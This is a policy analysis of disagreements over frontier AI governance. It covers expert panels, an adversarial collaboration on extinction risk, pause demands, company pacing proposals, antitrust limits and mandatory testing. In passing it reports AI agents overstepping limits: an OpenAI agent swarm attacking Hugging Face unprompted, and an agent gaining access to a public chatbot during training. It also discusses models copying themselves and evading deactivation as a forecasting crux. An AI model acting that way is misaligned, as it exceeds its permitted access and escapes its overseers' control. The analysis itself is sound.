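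Views stayed further apart on two questions that matter for frontier models. Fifty-eight percent agreed that the EU should regulate chips and computing power directly, and 21 percent disagreed. The panel also divided over whether international cooperation should focus mainly on the safety of frontier systems, with the average answer leaning towards no. One respondent found the language of safety partly reductive but thought it could make international cooperation possible. Someone with that view might support a frontier-safety treaty for diplomatic reasons without sharing its drafters' fears.

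The double question also revealed what Ojanen and colleagues call a desirability-probability gap. Eighty-six percent of the panel wanted strong global AI governance by the end of the decade, but only 28 percent thought it likely. Citizen panels and similar bodies also scored much higher for desirability than for likelihood. People seldom spend effort on demands they consider hopeless, so a mediator who judges an organisation by its campaigns may underestimate what it wants. If a government seriously offered a treaty, some parties might value it more than their earlier demands suggested.

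### Eleven sceptics and eleven people worried about catastrophe

The reasons people give are not always cruxes, so *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) used adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find the evidence that would change their minds. The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 at the Forecasting Research Institute.

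In an earlier forecasting tournament, all eleven sceptics had given AI less than a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100. Nine were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, and two were specialists in relevant fields. The eleven people in the concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected them to put that chance above 10 percent. The organisers began looking for them by taking recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

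The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the work, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum and in one-to-one video calls, where each had to summarize the other's view. Most of the calls had a moderator. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse so deep that the world's population or economy would stay tiny for a million years.

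The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25 to 20 percent. The sceptics' arguments accounted for little of this modest fall. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle, since each group could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms the other group used. The sceptics held that extinction would require many separate failures, that killing everyone is very hard, and that long chains of theory make poor forecasts. Their opponents started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. Participants in adversarial collaborations often keep their views, though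 perhaps not as firmly as these groups did. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, about 34 percent reported a change of belief, 24 percent reported none, and about 41 percent gave more complicated answers.

### How to score a crux

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all with a deadline of 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely catastrophe would be if the event happened. From these estimates, the organisers calculated how likely catastrophe would be if the event did not happen.

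Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent. She sees a 35 percent chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her forecast will rise to 28 percent. If it doesn't, her forecast will fall to 15.7 percent, because the two forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must average to her current 20 percent (0.35 × 28 + 0.65 × 15.7 = 20). She therefore expects her forecast to rise by 8 points or fall by 4.3, a weighted average movement of 5.6 points.

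The researchers' measure, value of information, puts this movement on a logarithmic scale because they think a move from 0.1 to 0.2 percent often matters more than one from 15 to 18 percent. It works like a penalty for surprise. Once the outcome is known, a forecaster's penalty is the negative base-10 logarithm of the probability she gave it. At 20 percent, Alice's expected penalty is −(0.2 log 0.2 + 0.8 log 0.8), or 0.2173. The same formula gives her expected penalty after each possible answer.

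| What Alice has learned | Her forecast | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 0.2173 |
| AI does copy itself and avoid shutdown | 28% | 0.2575 |
| It does not | 15.7% | 0.1888 |
| Average of the two answers, weighted 35 to 65 | 20% | 0.2128 |

The value of the question to Alice is the difference between the first row and the last, 0.0045. Knowing for certain whether catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.2173 to her, so this question has about 2 percent of the maximum value. That is about as good as the concerned group's best question, though it seems low for a question that would move her estimate by several points.

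A second measure, value of discrimination, scores how far the answer to a question would bring two people together. If one person puts the risk at 1 percent and another at 40, but both think catastrophe very likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it does not, they disagree only about growth, and their disagreement would end in 2030. None of the real questions came close to resolving a disagreement this way. The best concerned METR, an organisation then known as ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The question was whether METR or a similar body would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild". For the typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the answer would on average narrow the gap from 22.7 points to 21.5, or by about 5 percent.

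The median forecasts on some of the questions suggest why the groups were so hard to bring together. (Each figure is a separate median, so the rows do not describe any one person.)

| Event by 2030 | Chance of event: concerned / sceptics (%) | Concerned: risk if yes / if no (%) | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find models able to copy themselves, gain resources and evade deactivation | 25 / 1 | 25 / 23 | 1 / 0.1 |
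| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20 / 3 | 6 / 32 | 0.1 / 0.1 |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 30 / 5 | 28 / 17 | 1 / 0.02 |
| An enforced international agreement halts AI capabilities research for six months or more | 5 / 3 | 9 / 22 | 0.09 / 0.1 |
| The US government requires tests before deployment | 80 / 10 | 21 / 21 | 0.1 / 0.1 |

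Each side would learn most if people like themselves changed their minds. A large shift among alignment researchers, who work on making AI pursue the goals its designers intend, would not change the median sceptic's view. A mediator who wants to persuade the sceptics should therefore look for an expert they already trust.

Neither side's median forecast depended on whether the United States made tests compulsory, but this does not mean that participants thought testing was useless. Most seem to have considered what the world would be like if such a rule existed. A rule might reduce the danger, but its passage might also be a sign that AI had become alarming enough for Congress to act, and the two can cancel out in a forecast. For the same reason, the fall from 22 to 9 percent with a pause is not an estimate of what a pause would achieve.

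Arithmetic partly explains why the sceptics' estimates moved so little. A person's current estimate of a risk should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by likelihood. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent therefore cannot consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance of later putting it above 1 percent, because a 10 percent chance of a 1 percent estimate already contributes 0.1 percent to that average.

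CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues against using single probabilities at all, because uncertainty about AI comes mainly from ignorance rather than chance. It gives the example of a die with a star on one face that you can see, and possibly on three more that you cannot. The chance of rolling a star is one in six if you count only the star you know about, and four in six if you count all those that could be there. Part of the gap between the sceptics' 0.1 percent and the concerned group's 20 percent may come from a similar difference, since the sceptics wanted demonstrations and the concerned group gave weight to dangers that theory allows. If so, no single event before 2030 would remove that part of the gap.

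The two groups were much closer when asked about a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or very low well-being. The median sceptic put the probability at 30 percent and the median concerned participant at 40 percent. They differed mainly on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

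The forecasts may also exaggerate the conflict over rules. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that policy should be the same for a 1 percent chance that 60 percent of humanity dies as for a 25 percent chance. The project looked for cruxes about the danger, which are not necessarily cruxes about the rules. People whose risk estimates differ two-hundredfold could still support the same testing law if both estimates are above the level at which they want the state to act.

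### What events have settled so far

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* notes that most of the questions resolve in 2030, so there is no final score yet. The hacking incidents of 2026 bear on the best crux because they involved AI systems acting against outside targets, but they do not settle it, since an evaluator would have to conclude that models have all three abilities at once. The wording could also cause a dispute when the question resolves. "Evading deactivation" might mean only that spare copies start up when someone switches one off, or that a model can break into well-guarded computing clusters and run there, which is far harder.

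AI has advanced fastest in areas that had little effect on the sceptics' forecasts of catastrophe. Their median forecast was 0.12 percent whether or not AI passed the project's test of coding ability, and success at new mathematical problems would have raised it only from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Recent breakthroughs have therefore probably not converted these sceptics, whose doubts were probably about something other than these abilities.

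Recent progress counts against the sceptics' sense of timing. In the tournament they came from, superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and specialists expected it in 2030, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary source, reports a follow-up which found that superforecasters had given a probability of only 9.7 percent to benchmark results that then occurred. These figures cover all the tournament's superforecasters, not just the nine who joined the later project. They also do not address the argument that killing everyone is hard. The Forecasting Research Institute considers it an open question how much a forecaster's accuracy about 2030 should increase trust in their forecasts for 2100.

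### Who sits on the panel, and what anonymity hides

All three panels were small, and none was a random sample. Of the 33 people who let Schuett and colleagues publish their names, eleven listed Google DeepMind as their affiliation and one listed Anthropic. None listed OpenAI or Meta, though 18 respondents remain unnamed. The researchers concede that they probably favoured experts they knew. In the Delphi, about 11 percent of those invited answered the first round, and one person's answer shifts a result by about 5 points. Its second round included only one industry member, so the panel was unlikely to defend self-regulation.

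How much this matters depends on what the researchers wanted. A percentage from such a panel is weak evidence about experts in general, but a reason or a crux can be useful even if only one person thought of it, as long as others then test it. Rosenberg and colleagues chose people because they disagreed, which partly explains the size of the gap between them but doesn't explain why two months of argument barely reduced it.

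Anonymity lets a lab employee support a pause without offending their employer, but anonymous support does not commit the employer to anything. Respondents to the 2023 survey spoke only for themselves, and the researchers withheld the data on where each one worked. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the lukewarm response to notifying governments came from several labs or mostly from one.

Ojanen and colleagues handled this better by publishing the type of organisation behind each numbered respondent. Readers can see that the person who called the AI Act too complex worked in industry, and that the critic of Britain's voluntary testing worked for a campaign group or think tank. The labels are broad, though. The researchers had invited officials from the European Commission department that houses the AI Office, and five of the 19 second-round respondents were policymakers, so some of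 the people who rated the AI Office's resources as very important may have been rating their own department's resources.

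## The demand for a pause, 2023 to 2026

The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed in 2023 could endorse a pause without agreeing on when it should begin or how long it should last. The best-known demand for a pause, an open letter published on March 22, 2023, was more specific. In it, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit that works on threats to human survival, called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 the week before. FLI wanted the pause to be verifiable and include all the main developers, and wanted governments to impose one if the companies stalled. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules.

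### What the signatories wanted

The letter had more than 50,000 signatures within two months, according to *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), an interview study written for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, along with nearly every early signatory from MIT. Of the 143 people contacted, 37 contributed, 21 of them in interviews. Those without time to talk could fill in a form. The researchers asked first why they had signed, then how far they agreed with the letter, what they thought of AI at the time and where they hoped it would go.

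Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and nobody was strongly confident that it would happen. Some thought a pause would be a good idea, but several doubted that it was the right step. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line".

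They signed mainly to get attention. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement by many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to alert regulators because he thought they, rather than a thousand signatures, would make a difference. Others were thinking of the developers. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, said the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, since a company that slowed down alone might lose ground to its rivals.

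The signatories' concerns were just as varied. They talked about systems that nobody understands, careless engineering, disinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the concentration of power, and most did not share the fear of an apocalypse expressed in the letter. A six-month halt to training larger models would have done nothing about fraud committed with the models already on sale. The pause was therefore a position that served many signatories' interests poorly, and they might have preferred a law on testing or liability if someone had offered one.

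About a quarter of the people contacted for the study replied, MIT is overrepresented, and the paper was not peer-reviewed. When the interviews took place, the letter was already public and no laboratory had announced a pause, so some signatories may have remembered their hopes as lower than they were. But 37 people are enough to show that signing a letter is weak evidence that someone wants what it literally demands.

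### A halt, a ban and a request for tools

Two months after FLI's letter, OpenAI raised the idea of pacing AI development. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that leading developers could agree to limit the growth of frontier AI capability to a certain rate per year, backed by a new organisation, but did not specify the rate.

In October 2025, FLI published a Statement on Superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely and controllably, as well as strong public support. Replacing a fixed period with these two conditions, which might take decades to satisfy, dealt with the objection that nobody knew whether six months was long enough. But the statement left open who would judge the consensus and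 how much support would count. Pollsters can already get a majority for or against a ban on more powerful AI by changing the alternative they offer. The statement also gave regulators no way to tell that a training run was heading for superintelligence, whereas the 2023 limit, though crude, referred to a model that developers could identify.

In the third text, a July 2026 letter called "Pacing the Frontier", AI company employees asked for the ability to slow AI development, not for a halt. Their central request, quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, was government support for an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". People who wanted to use that ability immediately and people who wanted it only for emergencies could therefore both sign. The request leaves open how fast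 development should go, who would decide, and what would trigger a slowdown.

Even the meaning of "pacing" is disputed. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by a former OpenAI researcher, defines it as moderating when AI above a given level of capability arrives in a jurisdiction. By that definition, a pause is an extreme form of pacing, but the company heads who took up the word that autumn used it to mean something other than a pause.

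### Four positions in 2026

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out his case for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He had since changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

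He proposed three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access. Second, developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, replied within days that pacing did not mean stopping, though he accepted that progress would be slower than it could be. Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that OpenAI had begun writing "safety cases", explicit arguments that a training run is safe, before large runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward).

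On November 30 Amodei turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he called pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposed five principles for a law:

1. Developers would assess the risks each time they began to train or internally deploy a new frontier model, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models.
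3. Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators.
4. Developers would wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. The government could block a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

The fourth principle is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* describes the fifth as a power to halt development temporarily, which puts Amodei closer to supporting a pause than his rejection of the word suggests. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely.

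Hours later OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They argue that even perfectly aligned AI, which does what people intend, could escape human control if it became too intelligent for people to understand. They want limits, updated over time, on how far AI may surpass people, and proof of adequate safeguards before developers pass each capability threshold. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

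OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing between eight equally likely ones. Better models have lower scores. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's own scores. A company could comply with a perplexity limit even if its model had become much more capable in other ways, which is presumably why Altman and Brockman want other evaluations as well.

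The two companies also disagree about who should decide. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI's plan rests on an agreement between laboratories, while Amodei's rests on law. Altman and Brockman name nobody to verify compliance and no penalty for breaking the limits. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman called the plan a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.

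In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project supports Amodei's first three principles and the government's power to block models, but he also wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. He is the strongest advocate of a pause among these parties, yet he treats it as a first step toward an international slowdown. The pause would buy time and show China that the United States was serious, and American negotiators would then try very hard to get the slowdown. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

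American officials have mostly doubted that China would pause if the United States did. In a May 2025 interview with the New York Times, Vice President JD Vance said he did not know whether the United States could pause. He worried that China might carry on and leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI.

None of the four parties lists its cruxes, so the last column infers them from the arguments.

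| Party | Position | Interest | Likely crux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | A law to slow frontier AI, but no pause | Time for safety work without losing the lead to authoritarian states | Whether a modest slowdown is enough to make AI safe |
| Altman and Brockman | Limits and thresholds shared by all frontier developers | Human control of AI, at no disadvantage to cautious companies | Whether developers can measure capability and monitor stronger models |
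| AI Futures Project | A pause now, then an international deal | No dangerous AI until people know how to build it safely | Whether safety needs many years |
| Vance | Doubt about a pause by the United States alone | Protection from Chinese dominance | Whether China would pause too |

Amodei might still oppose a pause even if China joined it, because he also thinks that a pause would delay AI's benefits and that developers can build AI safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz would like him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If he would, his disagreement with the AI Futures Project is mainly about diplomacy; otherwise, a deal with Beijing would not resolve it.

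### Years of work and months of lead

The dispute between Amodei and Lifland depends on how much extra time safety research needs and how far American developers are ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States alone slows down for longer than its lead, a Chinese developer will reach dangerous capabilities first. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

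| Extra time safety needs | With a 6-month lead | With a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Enough, with 3 months left | Enough, with 9 months left |
| 9 months | 3 months short | Enough, with 3 months left |
| 18 months | 12 months short | 6 months short |
| 5 years | 54 months short | 48 months short |

Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years, even if AI helps with the research. If he is right, it follows, as he concludes, that the United States probably needs an international agreement. Amodei's own figures also weaken his position. In September he wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but his figures put the American lead at no more than a year, so even a one-year slowdown would use up all of it. A purely domestic slowdown would therefore probably fall short, unless something lengthened the lead.

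Amodei's answer to this is to slow China down. He supports three bills to tighten export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Suppose American developers would reach a dangerous capability in 24 months and Chinese developers in 33, a lead of nine months. If export controls cut Chinese progress to three quarters of its current speed, Chinese developers would need 44 months, and the Americans could delay by 20 months instead of nine. That covers most of Amodei's "year or two". For a five-year delay, Chinese progress would have to fall to about 39 percent of its current speed. Export controls could therefore make a plan that needs a year or two workable, but probably not one that needs many years.

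America's lead over China is uncertain. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models, some of the strongest of which are Chinese, trail closed ones by only about four months. But catching up with a leader is easier than overtaking one, so if American companies slowed down, their Chinese rivals would have less to imitate and might slow down too. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly says that America's lead is larger when judged by China's ability to push the frontier itself.

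How long safety work will take is even harder to estimate, because researchers have no agreed test for when they have solved alignment. Amodei and Lifland may also be aiming at different levels of safety. Amodei says an extra year or two could *greatly reduce* the risk, while Lifland wants developers to know *with high confidence* how to build superintelligence safely. Cutting a risk from 20 percent to 5 might meet Amodei's standard but would certainly fail Lifland's. Part of their disagreement is therefore about how much risk is acceptable, and better forecasts would not settle that part.

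Forecasts help show what Amodei's measures would achieve. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The second delay is probably longer because more generations of models would have to go through the wait before AI reached that point. These estimates are medians from the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model, and their uncertainty is wide. They also rest on assumptions that favor longer delays, namely that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

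By these estimates, the wait would use up 3.5 to 5 months of a US lead of six to twelve months. The United States would still have a comfortable lead if it is nearer twelve months ahead, but little would remain if it is nearer six. Lifland calls the wait helpful and recommends a longer one. A government could adopt the shorter wait without deciding who is right about the many years, and a qualified agency could extend it later, as Amodei proposes.

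Lifland is less enthusiastic about the fifth principle. He would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research and development than set thresholds that depend on safety improvements. Inspectors could in principle measure computing power, whereas someone has to judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough. He accepts that governments will have to make such judgments anyway, and still prefers this to leaving the judgments to the companies.

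### What the companies gave up

A company can call for a slowdown without giving anything up, so its conduct is better evidence of its interests. Along with the November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.) He said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and would extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory. No particular incident had prompted the delay.

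Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", since American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that it will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The two claims are compatible because Anthropic's research continues while the training run is on hold. The company could therefore lose a place in the commercial race without doing much to slow the arrival of dangerous AI.

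Anthropic had given investors a different account a month earlier. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the American securities regulator on October 26, before its initial public offering. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company disclosed a pretraining delay of more than a month under its risk factors. It said the delay was meant to protect model weights and intellectual property from theft. Anthropic also warned that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

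Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary by a software developer, treats the two announcements as one delay presented to two audiences. The dates make this likely but do not prove it. Both descriptions could be honest, because the same delay can make AI safer and cost money. But the version for investors also gives the company a selfish reason to wait, since any business would want to protect its most valuable property from theft, even if it cared nothing about alignment.

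Outsiders cannot verify the delay. As Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training starts, and the company itself decides when its safeguards are ready. The strongest external evidence for the delay is that a false statement in a share prospectus can lead to lawsuits, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something.

The share price does not show what the delay cost either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, but the index company MSCI was adding them to its global indexes that day, and funds that track those indexes had to buy them whatever they thought of the essay. The rise therefore does not clearly show that investors were unworried about Anthropic's revenue.

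Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt, and Anthropic decides which research belongs in which category. Lifland estimates that following the rule throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks. He sees some value in practising the technique. The wait is an easy way for Anthropic to find out whether a legally required one would work, but outsiders will learn little from it unless someone checks that the company complies.

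Embedded evaluators could do the checking, and Anthropic has started to let some in. METR, the testing organisation in the adversarial collaboration's best crux, worked inside the company from August 12 to October 29. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times). This supports Amodei's claim that AI is speeding up AI research. But Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the evaluators have the employee-like access they were promised.

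Anthropic's other conduct makes its interests look more mixed. Ten days after the September essay, it released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports the company's explanation that it wanted to slow down models that could fully automate AI research, and that current models could not. This explanation fits the essay's concern about self-improvement, but many readers of a call to "slow the pace" would have expected a slowdown to start sooner.

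In October, Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Under the draft, as Tech Trenches describes it, the government could stop a model only by going to a federal judge, and only if disaster was imminent, meaning more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden some state rules. By November 30, Amodei wanted an agency with power to block models, and said federal law should mostly be a floor that states could build on. He may have changed his mind after criticism, or the draft may have been closer to what the company expected to get, and a mediator would want to ask him which.

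For a mediator, the most revealing passage in Anthropic's S-1 may be the one about competition. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the company as telling investors that, beyond embedded evaluators, it would pace itself only if the whole industry did, and that it would lose to rivals unless it succeeded at using AI to improve AI. The later 14-day rule goes slightly further, but the pattern is still that Anthropic will accept small constraints alone and larger ones only if its competitors accept them too. A law that bound every frontier developer would serve that interest. It might also burden smaller firms trying to catch up, which Tech Trenches suspects is the intention.

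OpenAI's pauses appear to have been larger and less voluntary. Altman and Brockman write that in September the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost". They do not mention what led to the pause, but InfoCom, citing the technology site TechCrunch, links it to a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent gained access to a public chatbot during a training task. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* adds that after the Hugging Face attack OpenAI halted a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security.

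OpenAI also held back a new model at the end of September after it performed poorly in safety evaluations, as described in the L.A. Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). This is better evidence than a training delay because customers can see that a product has not appeared, and the company loses sales while it waits. But OpenAI was responding to faults it had already found in its own systems, so its decision is weak evidence of whether it would stop for a danger that was only forecast. Anthropic's six-week delay was a smaller sacrifice but, if Amodei's account is right, a precaution.

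### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

If each company would slow down on condition that the others did, they could sign an agreement to do so, but this could be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between businesses that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn a plain agreement between competitors to limit output without considering whether it had good effects. They judge less clear-cut arrangements by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. An agreement to delay training or releasing better models would deprive customers of products that competition would have given them sooner. Companies that broke the law could face criminal charges and private claims for triple damages.

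Safety is a weak defence in antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price because it thought cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court held that the law does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is dangerous. In a closer parallel, the government accused American carmakers in 1969 of jointly delaying pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. Their alleged purpose was the opposite of Amodei's, but the case shows that an agreement to hold back technology can break the law even if nobody fixes a price.

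The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to. A shared method for testing models is legally much safer than a shared timetable for training them. This may explain why Amodei and Altman sound further apart on the law than they are. Amodei says that some forms of coordination that would help with pacing are "legally challenging" and need government support. Altman says OpenAI does not need an antitrust exemption or a new law to start reassuring the public. His example is independent auditors, whom each company can hire without an agreement with its rivals. OpenAI's November plan is riskier because a binding capability threshold agreed between laboratories would determine when each could move ahead.

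Companies can reduce the antitrust risk in several ways. Each can make its own commitment and hope that others copy it. Anthropic did this with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI followed. This is lawful if the companies really decide independently, but a company can also drop its commitment if no one follows. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on a proposed agreement. In the letter, the department states whether it currently intends to sue, but this does not prevent customers or state governments from suing.

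Congress could also pass an antitrust exemption for safety agreements. Legislators would have to draw it narrowly, because companies that may discuss how fast to release models could easily end up discussing prices or shutting out a newcomer. Requiring a government official to approve each agreement could limit such abuse, but it would make the exemption resemble regulation.

Amodei's proposed law would avoid the antitrust problem, since companies that obey the same statute have not conspired. They may also campaign for it together, because American courts generally protect joint lobbying from antitrust claims. But Congress may take years to pass the law, or never pass it, whereas the companies could sign an agreement in weeks if that were legal.

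Any of these arrangements would need someone to check that companies kept their commitments. If rivals checked each other by exchanging training schedules and capability measurements, they would create a second antitrust problem, because the same information would help them coordinate in the market. Embedded evaluators could reduce this problem by inspecting each company separately and reporting only whether it had complied.

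## The demand for licensing and mandatory testing in the United States

A law that binds every frontier developer would spare them the antitrust risk of agreeing among themselves to slow down, and developers have proposed such laws since 2023. In May of that year Sam Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability. The agency could revoke the licence of a company that ignored its safety standards, and independent experts would audit compliance.

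Two years later Altman opposed the central part of this plan. When Senator Ted Cruz asked him in May 2025 about a heavy-handed system of prior approval, he said it would be disastrous. OpenAI had already asked the Trump administration to protect developers from state AI laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government.

Anthropic's demands moved in the opposite direction. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports that in June 2025 Amodei wanted a federal transparency standard, under which developers would disclose how they test their models and reduce the risks. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reports that the company endorsed California's SB 53 three months later, although it said it preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones.

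By June 2026 Amodei thought transparency was no longer enough and wanted binding rules modelled on aviation regulation. *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that a strict law written in 2023 or 2024 might have missed the real dangers, because nobody yet knew what form they would take or how to test for them. Amodei changed his mind because Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities.

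### Two company proposals from June 2026

OpenAI published a framework for federal law on June 2, and Anthropic followed eight days later. Both companies accepted that outside testing of the most capable models should be mandatory, but they disagreed about what should happen if a model turns out to be dangerous.

OpenAI's plan would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI, a Commerce Department office that already tests some models by voluntary agreement, would recommend changes but could not stop a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

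In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) argues that this plan is weakest against the worst risks, because publishing a warning does not prevent a release and holding a company liable for a biological attack does not undo it. The deadline also weakens the requirement most when CAISI is busiest. Suppose CAISI can evaluate two models at a time, needs 30 days for each pair, and has a 45-day limit. If five developers each submit a model in the same week, three of them can release before their tests are complete. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission.

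Anthropic would let the government block a dangerous model. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* limits the rules to models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps by a computer), from developers that have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The rules cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and the automation of AI research. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, would accept either a government agency or government-authorized private bodies as testers.

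His comparison with aviation suggests a stricter system than the one he proposes. A new airliner cannot enter service until its manufacturer has shown that it is safe and the Federal Aviation Administration has certified the design. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer could release a tested model unless the government found the risk unacceptable. Inconclusive tests would keep an airliner on the ground but probably wouldn't stop a model from being released. So neither company has returned to the licence that Altman requested in 2023.

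### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill

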